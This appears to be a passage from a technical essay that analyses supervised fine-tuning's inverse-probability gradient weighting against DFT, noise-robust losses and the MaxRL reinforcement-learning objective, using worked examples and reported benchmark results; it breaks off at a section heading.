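The same property of the logarithm appears in forecasting theory. A scoring rule rates a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse on average.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 60%. If the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4 = −0.67, a forecast of 90% scores −0.98, and a forecast of 100% scores minus infinity. If the score is the probability itself, an honest forecast scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, a forecast of 90% scores 0.58, and a forecast of 100% scores 0.60, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain.

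The inverse probability explains why the true probabilities maximize the expected logarithmic score but generally not the expected linear score. Let f(π) be the score when an outcome with true probability q occurs after being forecast with probability π. Moving a little probability from one outcome to another leaves the expected score unchanged only if q f′(π) is the same for both. If f(π) = log π, the derivative is 1/π, so the ratios q/π must be equal across outcomes, which means π = q. If f(π) = π, the derivative is 1, so the values of q would have to be equal. When they differ, moving probability to the more likely outcome always raises the expected score.

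With three or more outcomes, the logarithm is the only smooth score of this form that is strictly proper, up to scaling and an added constant. For a forecaster to score best by reporting its true beliefs, whatever they are, q f′(q) must be constant, so f′(q) must be proportional to 1/q. Any method that multiplies the SFT loss by a frozen weight that varies with the demonstrated token's probability therefore changes the target. This applies to DFT, GFT's threshold, and the weights that Sabbaghi and colleagues derived.

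A loss can avoid the inverse probability and keep the same optimum if it also uses the probabilities of the other responses. The quadratic score 2π(y*|x) − Σ π(y|x)², with the sum over all y, is strictly proper. In the rain example, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.52, while a forecast of certain rain has 0.20. The score's gradient is a policy gradient with the frozen reward 2(1[y = y*] − π(y|x)), which lies between −2 and 2. So if large rewards were the only problem with SFT, we could remove them without changing the optimum.

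### Two acceptable answers

Suppose a prompt asks for a synonym of "big", and 60% of the demonstrations say "large" while 40% say "huge". Let π₁ and π₂ be the model's probabilities for the two words, and suppose it gives no others. Cross-entropy pushes the first logit by 1 − π₁ when the demonstration is "large" and by −π₁ when it is "huge", so the average push is

0.6(1 − π₁) − 0.4π₁ = 0.6 − π₁.

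This is positive when π₁ is below 0.6 and negative when it is above, so the model settles at (0.6, 0.4).

DFT multiplies each push by the probability of the demonstrated word. The average becomes

0.6π₁(1 − π₁) − 0.4π₂π₁ = 0.2π₁π₂,

because 1 − π₁ = π₂. The second logit gets the opposite push. For any finite logits, 0.2π₁π₂ is positive, so the model always moves towards (1, 0). Even if it starts at (0.6, 0.4), where it matches the demonstrators exactly, DFT moves it away. Unlike subtracting a baseline, removing the inverse probability changes the average update and the place where training stops.

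In the policy-gradient form, DFT gives "large" a reward of 0.6 and "huge" a reward of 0.4, averaged over the demonstrations. These rewards are fixed, so always answering "large" earns the highest average reward. SFT's average rewards are 0.6/π₁ and 0.4/π₂. When the model's probabilities are (0.9, 0.1), these rewards are 0.67 and 4, which pushes the model back towards "huge". At (0.6, 0.4), both are 1. Training can stop at a mixture because an answer's reward falls as the model gives that answer more often, so the reward must depend on the model for it to match the demonstrators.

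DFT can also be slow to reach its target. If the model starts with a probability of 0.01 on "large" and 0.99 on the alternative, SFT's first push on "large" is 0.59 and DFT's is 0.002. With plain gradient ascent in very small steps and the same learning rate, DFT takes about 44 times as long as SFT to raise the probability of "large" to 0.5.

Real datasets rarely repeat a prompt hundreds of times, but similar prompts and prefixes lead to similar word choices, and a network generalises across them. Sabbaghi and colleagues found signs of the predicted collapse in training on mathematics. The DFT model's output entropy fell towards zero, leaving the model nearly deterministic, while the SFT model's stayed high.

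### The word "ill-posed"

Following Jacques Hadamard, a mathematical problem is called well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and a small change in the data changes the solution only a little. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

Wu and colleagues use "ill-posed" differently, writing that large gradients yield "an ill-posed reward structure and unstable optimization". They cite two papers here. *On the Difficulty of Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) analyses gradients that explode or vanish as they pass back through many time steps. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) shows that batch normalisation can make gradients explode in very deep networks. In both papers, the problem comes from multiplying many Jacobians, not from a small target probability. The citations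 fit "unstable optimization", which is a claim about gradient size, better than they fit "ill-posed".

Under the standard definition, SFT can fail the existence condition. With one demonstration per prompt and a flexible enough model, the loss keeps falling as the probability of each demonstration approaches 1. It approaches zero only as the logits grow without limit, so no finite parameter setting is optimal. The same happens in logistic regression when the data are separable: if some linear rule classifies every example correctly, scaling up its coefficients always raises the likelihood.

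DFT has the same problem, because p also increases towards 1 without reaching it. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, or a limit on training steps keeps the logits from growing without bound under either loss. In the example with two synonyms, SFT has a finite optimum, with the logits 0.41 apart, while DFT still has none.

DFT does worse than SFT on the other two conditions, so SFT is better-posed when judged by the distribution it converges to. If the demonstrations split exactly 50–50, every mixture of the two words has the same average DFT loss, so the optimum is not unique. If the split moves from 50.1–49.9 to 49.9–50.1, the DFT optimum jumps from always saying "large" to always saying "huge", while the probability of "large" at SFT's optimum falls by 0.002.

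The word does fit the problem of maximising the inverse-probability reward when the reward changes with the model, since every model is then equally good. But SFT solves a different problem.

### Biased for which quantity?

An estimator is biased if its average differs from the quantity it is meant to estimate. Whether the SFT gradient is biased, as Wu and colleagues claim, therefore depends on what it is meant to estimate. The table compares three possible quantities, assuming that examples are chosen at random and DFT weights are computed for whole responses.

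| Quantity whose gradient we want | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log-probability of a demonstration | Unbiased | Biased |
| Chance that the model's response matches a demonstration | Biased | Unbiased |
| Chance that the model's response is correct, when several responses are | Biased in general | Biased in general |

Reinforcement learning with an answer checker would improve the quantity in the last row. Suppose A and B are correct and C is wrong, and the model's probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The gradient of the probability of a correct answer with respect to B's logit is +0.12. If the only demonstration is A, SFT pushes B's logit by −0.3 and DFT pushes it by −0.09. Both lower the logit of a correct answer because the training data doesn't show that B is correct.

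The trained model can be biased as well. Suppose we collect 11 independent demonstrations from the 60–40 source. The SFT optimum gives "large" its share of the sample, which averages 0.6 over repeated samples. The DFT optimum gives "large" probability 1 if at least six demonstrations are "large", and 0 otherwise. A sample has at least six about 75% of the time, so the probability DFT assigns to "large" averages about 0.75.

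### The case for a different target

Consistency is guaranteed only in the limit of unlimited data. When a prompt has a single demonstration, the likelihood is highest if the model gives that response a probability of 1, even if the expert would have given it only one time in ten. Sabbaghi and colleagues aim to match the expert's whole distribution instead, and they prove that the ideal update after seeing one response sets its probability to the expert's. If the expert's probability is 0.6, the update should raise a model's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 but lower it from 0.8 to 0.6. SFT raises the probability in both cases, so its large-sample guarantee gives little protection against overfitting a small sample.

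The theorem also does not account for what a model learned in pretraining. Li and colleagues note that the classical results favouring log-likelihood concern classifiers trained from scratch on small problems. In post-training, the model has already learned much about the task, and the demonstrations may contain thousands of noisy tokens. Li and colleagues argue that training the model to reproduce every token can harm generalisation. On this view, a demonstrated token to which the model assigns very low probability is weak evidence about how to solve the next problem.

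The data distribution may not be the right target. A person who asks for the solution to an equation wants a correct answer, not a random sample of what people write. Suppose 40% of demonstrations are correct and the other 60% are spread evenly over 20 mistakes, at 3% each. A model that matches the data is right 40% of the time, while a model at the DFT optimum is always right because it always gives the most common answer. The same holds whenever the correct answer is more common than any single mistake, even if most demonstrations are wrong.

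But if the 60% all make the same mistake, the DFT optimum is always wrong. A correct answer can also fail to be the most common response because people word it differently. Suppose 90% of responses are correct but split equally among 90 phrasings, so each phrasing makes up 1% of responses. If the other 10% all give the same wrong response, that response is the most common, and whole-response DFT converges to it. Weighting single tokens may avoid this, depending on where the phrasings diverge. Favouring the most common answer is therefore safest when each question has one correct answer and one way to write it, as in classification.

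### Losses that resist wrong labels

Researchers studying wrong labels in image and text classification arrived at the DFT loss years earlier. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) examines the mean absolute error, which equals 2 − 2p for a softmax classifier that gives the labelled class probability p. This loss has gradient −2∇p, twice DFT's gradient for a single token.

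Their main theorem uses the fact that this loss is symmetric: if we add up the losses for all k possible labels, the total is always 2k − 2, whatever the classifier predicts. Suppose a fraction η of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other k − 1 classes. If R is the average loss on clean labels, the average loss on noisy ones is

(1 − η)R + (η/(k − 1))(2k − 2 − R) = 2η + (1 − ηk/(k − 1))R.

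As long as η is below (k − 1)/k, the factor on R is positive, so the noisy loss and the clean loss have the same minimiser. With ten classes, the theorem holds for any noise rate below 90%. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Human mistakes are seldom this evenly spread. Ghosh and colleagues also cover noise whose rates depend on the true class, but under stricter conditions. Some classifier in the family must achieve zero loss on clean data, and each wrong label must be less common than the correct one. The second condition also determined the result in the equation example.

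They also state that the mean absolute error is lowest when the predictions equal the true class probabilities. That is correct for the distance between the two distributions, but not for the average loss over sampled labels, which training minimises. With labels split 60–40, the average loss is 0.96 for a prediction of (0.6, 0.4) and 0.80 for (1, 0). This mistake doesn't affect the noise theorem, but it obscures that minimising this loss does not produce calibrated probabilities.

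The theorem also does not explain why cross-entropy should do badly. With 60% uniform noise and ten classes, the correct label still appears 40% of the time and each wrong one about 7%. A flexible classifier with unlimited data would learn these proportions and still rank the correct class first. Any loss of accuracy must come from limited data or from the limits of the model and its training, as when a network memorises individual wrong labels.

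Ghosh and colleagues tested this by corrupting training labels and measuring accuracy on clean test data. The table gives average accuracy over six runs, in per cent, for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and news topics (Reuters newswire). Squared error is the negative of the quadratic score above, plus a constant.

| Data | Loss | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
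| MNIST | Cross-entropy | 99.36 | 91.38 | 58.88 |
| MNIST | Mean absolute error | 99.16 | 98.86 | 97.99 |
| MNIST | Squared error | 99.21 | 98.68 | 97.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 78.12 | 55.98 | 30.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean absolute error | 78.10 | 70.11 | 53.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Squared error | 80.74 | 70.27 | 52.57 |
| Newswire | Cross-entropy | 78.42 | 69.05 | 46.70 |
| Newswire | Mean absolute error | 80.81 | 75.53 | 63.57 |
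| Newswire | Squared error | 79.16 | 66.26 | 40.78 |

The linear loss resists noise far better than cross-entropy on all three datasets. Under noise, squared error does about as well as the linear loss on the images, although its target is still the data distribution, but it does worse than cross-entropy on the news data. So a robust loss can sometimes keep the maximum-likelihood target, but removing the inverse probability isn't enough to make a loss robust.

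Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) compared the same two gradients in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, seven years before Wu and colleagues and without using the terms policy or reward. They interpreted the factor 1/p in the cross-entropy gradient as giving more weight to difficult examples, which helps when the labels are clean but causes overfitting when they are wrong.

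Zhang and Sabuncu also compared the linear loss with cross-entropy on clean data. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the linear loss reached at most 38.29% test accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven passes. They attribute the gap to the missing emphasis on difficult examples. Their networks had to learn the classes from scratch, whereas a pretrained language model already predicts many demonstrated tokens well. The gap should therefore be smaller in fine-tuning, unless the material is unfamiliar to the model.

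Their remedy was the loss (1 − p^α)/α, with α between 0 and 1. It becomes cross-entropy as α approaches 0 and is the linear loss at α = 1. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^α. At α = 0.7, an example with p = 0.01 keeps about 4% of its cross-entropy weight, compared with 1% under the linear loss. Li and colleagues use the same family of losses for language models and extend it to α above 1.

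The balance condition from the section on scoring rules implies that, for α below 1, the compromise has optimal probabilities proportional to q^(1/(1−α)). With α = 0.7, the 60–40 split becomes about 79–21. The optimum is the same as that of SFT followed by sampling at temperature 1 − α, because sampling at temperature T raises a model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1.

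DFT corresponds to sampling at temperature zero, or greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. For a model flexible enough to reach both optima, sampling after token-level DFT gives the same text as greedy decoding after SFT, apart from ties. The SFT model can also produce less common answers at a higher temperature, while the DFT model no longer can. If DFT's only advantage were a preference for common answers, greedy decoding should remove it. In tests by Sabbaghi and colleagues on 500 competition problems, greedy decoding removed the advantage for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where SFT scored 61.6% and DFT 59.2%. With 7 billion parameters, DFT still led by 65.4% to 53.4%, so the change of loss must also have affected what the larger model learned from limited data.

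### Noisy demonstrations

Wu and colleagues cite a precedent from robotics for learning from noisy data. *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021) studies behavioural cloning, the counterpart of SFT in which a robot learns to copy an expert's actions. The expert normally acts optimally but, with a small probability at each step, follows some other policy because of a distraction or slip. Ordinary cloning fits these mistakes along with the good actions.

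Their algorithm begins with ordinary cloning, which gives every action a weight of 1. It then trains a new set of models from scratch, weighting each demonstrated action by the probability that the previous set gave it, and repeats this step. If each round fits its weighted data exactly, the 60–40 split becomes 69–31 after the second round and 77–23 after the third. After n rounds, the probabilities are proportional to qⁿ, which is the SFT optimum at temperature 1/n. After ten rounds, the more common action has a probability of 98%.

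Sasaki and Yamashina deliberately make the model concentrate on the most common action. If slips are rare enough, the peak of the demonstrators' distribution lies near the optimal action, and the repeated weighting moves the model towards it. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, by Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2021), connects this problem with the work on wrong labels. It proves that imitation can tolerate noisy demonstrations if training minimises a classification loss that is symmetric in the same sense as the mean absolute error.

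DFT resembles the robotics algorithm, except that it recomputes the weights at every step instead of after every round, and takes its first weights from a model that hasn't been trained on the demonstrations. Sasaki and Yamashina fit the demonstrations with equal weights before they use any probabilities to identify mistakes, so a low probability means that the action is rare among the demonstrations. GOLD also starts with an equally weighted fit. In DFT, a low probability at the start may mean that the token is a mistake or that the model has yet to learn it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and advise using ordinary SFT to teach new facts.

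## Putting the inverse probability into reinforcement learning

DFT takes a factor of 1/p out of supervised fine-tuning. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proposes adding the same factor to reinforcement learning, in a method called MaxRL. The paper considers tasks where a program can check each response, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Here p is the pass rate, the chance that a response sampled from the model passes the check.

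With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, ordinary reinforcement learning follows ∇p, averaged over prompts, where p is the model's probability of passing. Maximum likelihood would instead follow ∇log p = ∇p/p, which gives a prompt the model solves once in a hundred attempts 50 times the weight of one it solves half the time. Tajwar and colleagues argue that maximum likelihood is the natural objective for such tasks, and that people maximise expected reward only because they can't differentiate through sampling and checking.

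### The logarithm as a series

The standard series for log(1 − u), with u = 1 − p, gives

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ].

The quantity (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent samples all fail. So 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is pass@k, the probability that at least one of them is correct, and its gradient is

∇pass@k = k (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p.

The k-th term of the series for log p has gradient (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p, which is the pass@k gradient divided by k. Adding up the terms gives

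∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Since pass@1 is p, ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, and in this sense maximises a first-order approximation to the log-likelihood. The approximation, log p ≈ p − 1, is the tangent line to the logarithm at p = 1, so it is accurate only for prompts that the model nearly always solves. At p = 0.9 the approximation is −0.10 and the true value is −0.105, but at p = 0.01 they are −0.99 and −4.6.

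If we stop after T terms, the factors multiplying ∇p form a geometric series:

1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)ᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/p.

At p = 0.01, this weight is 1 for ordinary training, about 14.9 with 16 terms, 63 with 100 terms and 100 in the limit. It never exceeds the number of terms, T. With 16 terms, a prompt at p = 0.0001 gets a weight of just under 16, compared with 10,000 in the limit.

### Averaging only the successes

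The gradient of p is the mean of reward times score. Dividing it by p, the probability of success, turns it into the mean score among successful responses:

∇log p = E[ ∇log π(y|x), given that y passes the check ].

The factor 1/p no longer appears because this conditional mean already includes it as the normalising constant. If y* is the only successful response, the formula reduces to ∇log π(y*|x), the SFT gradient. A demonstration therefore supplies the successful response that MaxRL has to find by sampling.

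MaxRL estimates the conditional mean by sampling N responses, checking them, and averaging the scores of the K that pass. REINFORCE sums the same scores but divides by N. If no sample passes, the MaxRL estimate is zero.

Those zeros are what cut off the series. Whenever at least one sample passes, the successes are independent draws from the conditional distribution, so the expected estimate is exactly ∇log p. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so the expected estimate over all groups of N samples is

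(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) ∇p/p,

which is the gradient of the series with N terms. At p = 0.01 and N = 16, about 85% of groups contain no success and contribute nothing. The other 15% contribute 100∇p on average, for an overall mean of 14.9∇p. The estimator is thus unbiased for the truncated objective, though not for log p itself. Drawing more samples makes REINFORCE less noisy but leaves its objective alone, while in MaxRL it also moves the objective closer to log p.

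Tajwar and colleagues train with a version that also subtracts the average score of all N samples to reduce noise. Each response then has the advantage (r − r̄)/r̄, where r̄ = K/N is the group's average reward. With one success among 16 samples, the success gets +15 and each failure gets −1. With eight successes, each success gets +1 and each failure still gets −1.

When every sample fails, the subtraction alone would lower the probability of all 16 responses. Tajwar and colleagues skip the update instead, which they found simpler and more effective. This removes the last term of the series, so the weight at p = 0.01 falls from 14.9 to 14.0. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) derives the same series of N − 1 terms as a limit of its method, which weights the responses in a group by a softmax of their rewards.

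*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) rearranges the MaxRL update into a form without 1/p. If a share p of the group succeeds, the update is proportional to

(1 − p) × (mean score of successes − mean score of failures).

The same rearrangement for ordinary reinforcement learning with a mean-reward baseline gives p(1 − p) in place of 1 − p. The same two factors appear in the pull on a demonstrated token's logit, which is proportional to 1 − p in SFT and to p(1 − p) in token-level DFT.

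### What happened in training

The main comparison is with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, this weights each prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)) when the groups are large.

| Pass rate p | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 terms | Maximum likelihood |
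|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives extra weight to hard prompts, but it gives just as much to prompts the model almost always solves.

Tajwar and colleagues began with image classification, where they could compute the exact maximum-likelihood gradient. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet, sampling class labels from the model and rewarding the correct one. With 1,024 or more samples per image, MaxRL came close to matching ordinary cross-entropy training. GRPO improved with more samples but stayed behind, and REINFORCE hardly learned.

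This experiment is the closest to SFT because each image has a single accepted label. The gradient that REINFORCE estimates, ∇p, is also the DFT gradient for a one-token response. REINFORCE's failure here is consistent with Zhang and Sabuncu's finding that the linear loss learns very slowly from scratch. But part of the failure may be due to small step sizes. An untrained classifier with 1,000 classes starts at p ≈ 0.001, where ∇p is a thousandth of ∇log p, and the optimiser was plain gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't rescale small gradients. The largest learning rate in the experiment was only ten times the standard one.

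The next two tasks had no exact gradient to compare with. In one, a transformer with 3 million parameters learned to find paths through mazes drawn from a set of a million. In the other, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct trained for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both used 128 samples per prompt. The table gives scores in per cent. PKPO, one of the methods listed, maximises pass@16 directly.

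| Method | Maze pass@1 | Maze pass@256 | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with a bonus for varied output | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that uses the other samples' average reward as a baseline, scored 27.5% and 48.5% on GSM8K. MaxRL's gain on this task is modest in pass@1 and very large in pass@1024. GRPO and RLOO learned faster at first and peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL did not overtake them until about 30 passes.

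MaxRL beat PKPO at pass@16, the quantity PKPO maximises, by 60.3% to 53.6% on GSM8K and 92.2% to 76.7% on the mazes. It also beat RLOO at pass@1, which RLOO maximises. So the results can't be explained just by each method achieving its own objective. A likelier explanation is that extra weight on hard prompts keeps more of them useful for training. A prompt with no successful samples gives no update under REINFORCE, RLOO, GRPO or MaxRL, and throughout training MaxRL found at least one correct response for a larger share of prompts.

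At a larger scale, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 samples per problem. They compared MaxRL with GRPO on four benchmarks. MaxRL had similar or better pass@1, and its pass@k was higher than that of both the base model and GRPO in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage.

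When they instead took the most common answer among thousands of samples, the 4-billion-parameter MaxRL model scored 14% on BeyondAIME, compared with 7% for GRPO. On MATH-500, MaxRL scored 74.0% and GRPO 72.4%. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, MaxRL scored 26.7% and GRPO 23.3%, a difference of one problem.

Tajwar and colleagues also suggest that MaxRL can teach abilities that the base model lacks. With 4,096 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, the MaxRL model solved 27 of the 30 at least once, while the base and GRPO models each solved 23. Three of those 27 were problems that neither of the other models solved. But the analysis of these three problems covers only 15 correct responses out of 12,288 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would produce about 12 correct answers in that many attempts. They report that the base model assigns these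 responses low probability, but it would also assign low probability to an unusual lucky guess.

There is little independent evidence so far. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model on problems it poses for itself, uses the MaxRL advantage. Its early runs showed no large or consistent difference between this advantage and GRPO's normalisation, but they were not a controlled comparison.

### Weights between and beyond

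If changing the weight from 1 to 1/p helps, a weight between the two, or one larger than 1/p, might help more. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies weights of the form p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning, γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood, and larger values weight hard prompts even more heavily. At p = 0.01, the weights for γ = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 are 1, 10, 100 and 10,000.

As with the logarithm, Zheng expands each weight in powers of 1 − p, keeps N terms, and derives an unbiased estimator of the truncated gradient. The estimator averages the scores of the K successes, as MaxRL does, and multiplies the average by a number that depends on K, N and γ. With one success in 16 samples, this multiplier is 1/16 for γ = 0, 0.28 for γ = 0.5, 1 for γ = 1 and 8.5 for γ = 2. γ = 1 corresponds to MaxRL, where a group with one success counts as much as a group with many. For larger γ, groups with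 few successes count more, even though they give the noisiest estimates of the direction.

Zheng argues that closeness to maximum likelihood is not enough to justify choosing γ = 1. A larger γ also makes updates larger, so in a comparison at one learning rate, it can perform better because of the bigger step rather than a better objective. He proposes fixing the length of the update and choosing the γ that gives the largest improvement in the evaluation metric after subtracting a penalty for noise.

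Without the noise penalty, this rule always selects γ = 0 when the metric is average pass@1, because a short step of fixed length raises average pass@1 most when it follows that metric's gradient. Yet MaxRL had higher pass@1 than RLOO after full training runs. The rule is based on a single step, so it misses any benefit that builds up as the model starts to solve more prompts. Zheng's illustrations are stylised curves, but Tajwar and colleagues trained models with γ = 0.5. MaxRL did better than γ = 0.5 on the mazes and GSM8K, and matched or beat it with Qwen3-4B-Base. They used the same settings for both, so they did not follow Zheng's recommendation to fix the length of the update.

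### An earlier comparison in semantic parsing

Nine years before MaxRL, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues compared the same two objectives in *From Language to Programs* (2017) for semantic parsing, the task of turning instructions into executable programs. Their training data gave the correct result of each instruction but not the program, so any program with the right result earned a reward of 1. They noted that reinforcement learning maximises the sum over examples of p, the probability of a correct result, while maximum marginal likelihood maximises the product. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the sum of log p, so the objectives again differ in using p or log p.

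Guu and colleagues also derived the conditional form of the gradient. Expected reward weights each successful program's score by the program's probability. Marginal likelihood divides that weight by p, so the weights within each example add up to 1, however rarely the model succeeds. MaxRL adds the link between the number of samples and the truncated objective.

With the same search procedure and a model trained from scratch, the marginal-likelihood weights gave accuracies of 48%, 34% and 34% on sequences of five instructions in three domains, while the expected-reward weights gave less than 1% in all three. The two methods scored much closer to each other in their usual forms. REINFORCE scored 45%, 37% and 34%, against 47%, 32% and 33% for marginal likelihood with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial programs at each step. REINFORCE made progress only when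 some of its choices were random, and Guu and colleagues point out that this randomness also evens out the weights.

Weighting successes cannot help when the model samples no correct program, and the random choices address this problem. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (2018) observes that this can happen when there are many possible programs, so researchers sometimes bias the sampling towards programs that earn a reward.

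Dividing by p doesn't help the model choose between successful programs either. Guu and colleagues found an average of at least 1,600 programs per example that gave the right result, but almost all of them were incorrect interpretations of the instruction. If an incorrect program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it gets 99% of the weight under both objectives. They therefore tried giving all successful programs in an example equal weight. Accuracy rose from 34% to 42% in the domain with the most complex programs but fell from 34% to 24% in another.

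### One accepted response or many

Equal weighting brings back the inverse probability of the individual response. Suppose a checker accepts responses A and B, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 and gives a wrong response, C, the remaining 0.90. The pass rate is 0.10. The table shows the rewards for A and B in the policy-gradient form and the resulting push on the logits of A, B and C.

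| Training method | Reward for A | Reward for B | Push on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood of a correct response | 10 | 10 | +0.81, +0.09, −0.90 |
| Equal weight on A and B | 5.6 | 50 | +0.41, +0.49, −0.90 |
| SFT with B as the demonstration | 0 | 100 | −0.09, +0.99, −0.90 |

Maximizing the likelihood of a correct response divides the reward by the total probability of all accepted responses, so A and B receive the same reward. SFT instead divides by the probability of the one demonstrated response. These probabilities are equal only when there is a single accepted response.

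MaxRL's results count against any argument that a reward is harmful merely because it contains 1/p. The factor can direct training towards problems that the model seldom solves, and in these experiments that usually helped. But this doesn't show that the factor helps SFT, because MaxRL applies it to the model's own responses, each approved by a checker, whereas SFT also copies any mistakes in its demonstrations. With 16 samples per prompt, MaxRL would almost never sample the earlier 200-token demonstration, while SFT trains on it at every pass through the data.

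The factor also affects the final model less in MaxRL than in SFT with varied demonstrations. In MaxRL, expected reward and log-likelihood are both highest when the model passes the check on every prompt, so if the model can reach that point, dividing by p changes only how it gets there. In SFT with varied demonstrations, dividing by p also changes the final model.

We also can't tell from MaxRL's results whether DFT's token weights are a good idea, because MaxRL changes only the weight of each prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage.

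## What the experiments show about the inverse-probability explanation

The inverse-probability weight appears in every SFT run, including the runs that work well, so the identity alone isn't enough to predict where SFT will generalise badly. Wu and colleagues also claim that the weight causes SFT to generalise poorly. If they are right, removing it should help on most tasks, but only a little on data where the average gradient contains no inverse probability, such as a model's own correct answers.

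### The main results

Wu and colleagues trained five base models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. They tested each model on five mathematics benchmarks, sampling 16 answers per question at temperature 1.0. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Base | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
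| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

DFT beat SFT in all 25 combinations of model and benchmark. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT gained 15.66 points over the base model, about 7.5 times SFT's gain of 2.09. (The paper's text says 5.9 times, which doesn't match its own table.)

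Some of the 25 comparisons depend on very few correct answers. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 16 runs produce 480 answers. LLaMA-3.1-8B got two of them right after DFT and none after SFT. The counts for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are more informative, with about 32 correct answers before training, 12 after SFT and 41 after DFT.

A badly chosen learning rate doesn't seem to explain the gap. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at four rates between 0.00001 and 0.0002, and DFT did better at every one. Both methods did best at the two middle rates. Changing the batch size from 32 to 256 made little difference to either.

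Outside text-only mathematics, DFT's advantage over SFT was mostly smaller. After training on general instructions, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 41.84% with DFT and 39.10% with SFT on programming tasks in eight languages. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which also accepts images, was tested on two sets of math problems with diagrams. On MathVerse it scored 37.54% with DFT and 35.66% with SFT, and on WeMath both methods raised its score from 4.10% to about 23.5%. The largest gap was on HumanEval, a Python benchmark, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 62.2% to 54.9% with SFT and rose to 67.7% with DFT.

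Better data closed part of the gap in mathematics. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 45,000 problems from OpenR1-Math, with reasoning written by the model DeepSeek-R1 and checked for correct final answers. After three passes through this data, SFT averaged 29.16% and DFT 38.19%. SFT scored 11 points higher than in the NuminaMath run, and DFT 7 points higher. The inverse probability was present in both SFT runs, so it can't explain why the second scored so much higher. But DFT still led by 9 points, so wrong final answers in the data are not the whole reason for its lead.

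Wu and colleagues also compared DFT with importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), which Qin and Springenberg derived from their lower bound. DFT had the higher average on four of the five models, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. On the fifth, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, iw-SFT averaged 39.60% and DFT averaged 37.15%.

DFT's narrowest lead over iw-SFT is uncertain. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, iw-SFT averaged 30.28%, while DFT's average is 31.58% in one of the paper's tables and 30.67% in another, apparently for the same set-up. The two tables also differ by more than 4 points on AMC 2023. Since iw-SFT uses a different weight, its strong results on the Qwen models suggest that a method can get most of the benefit without exactly cancelling the inverse probability.

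### Repeating the comparison

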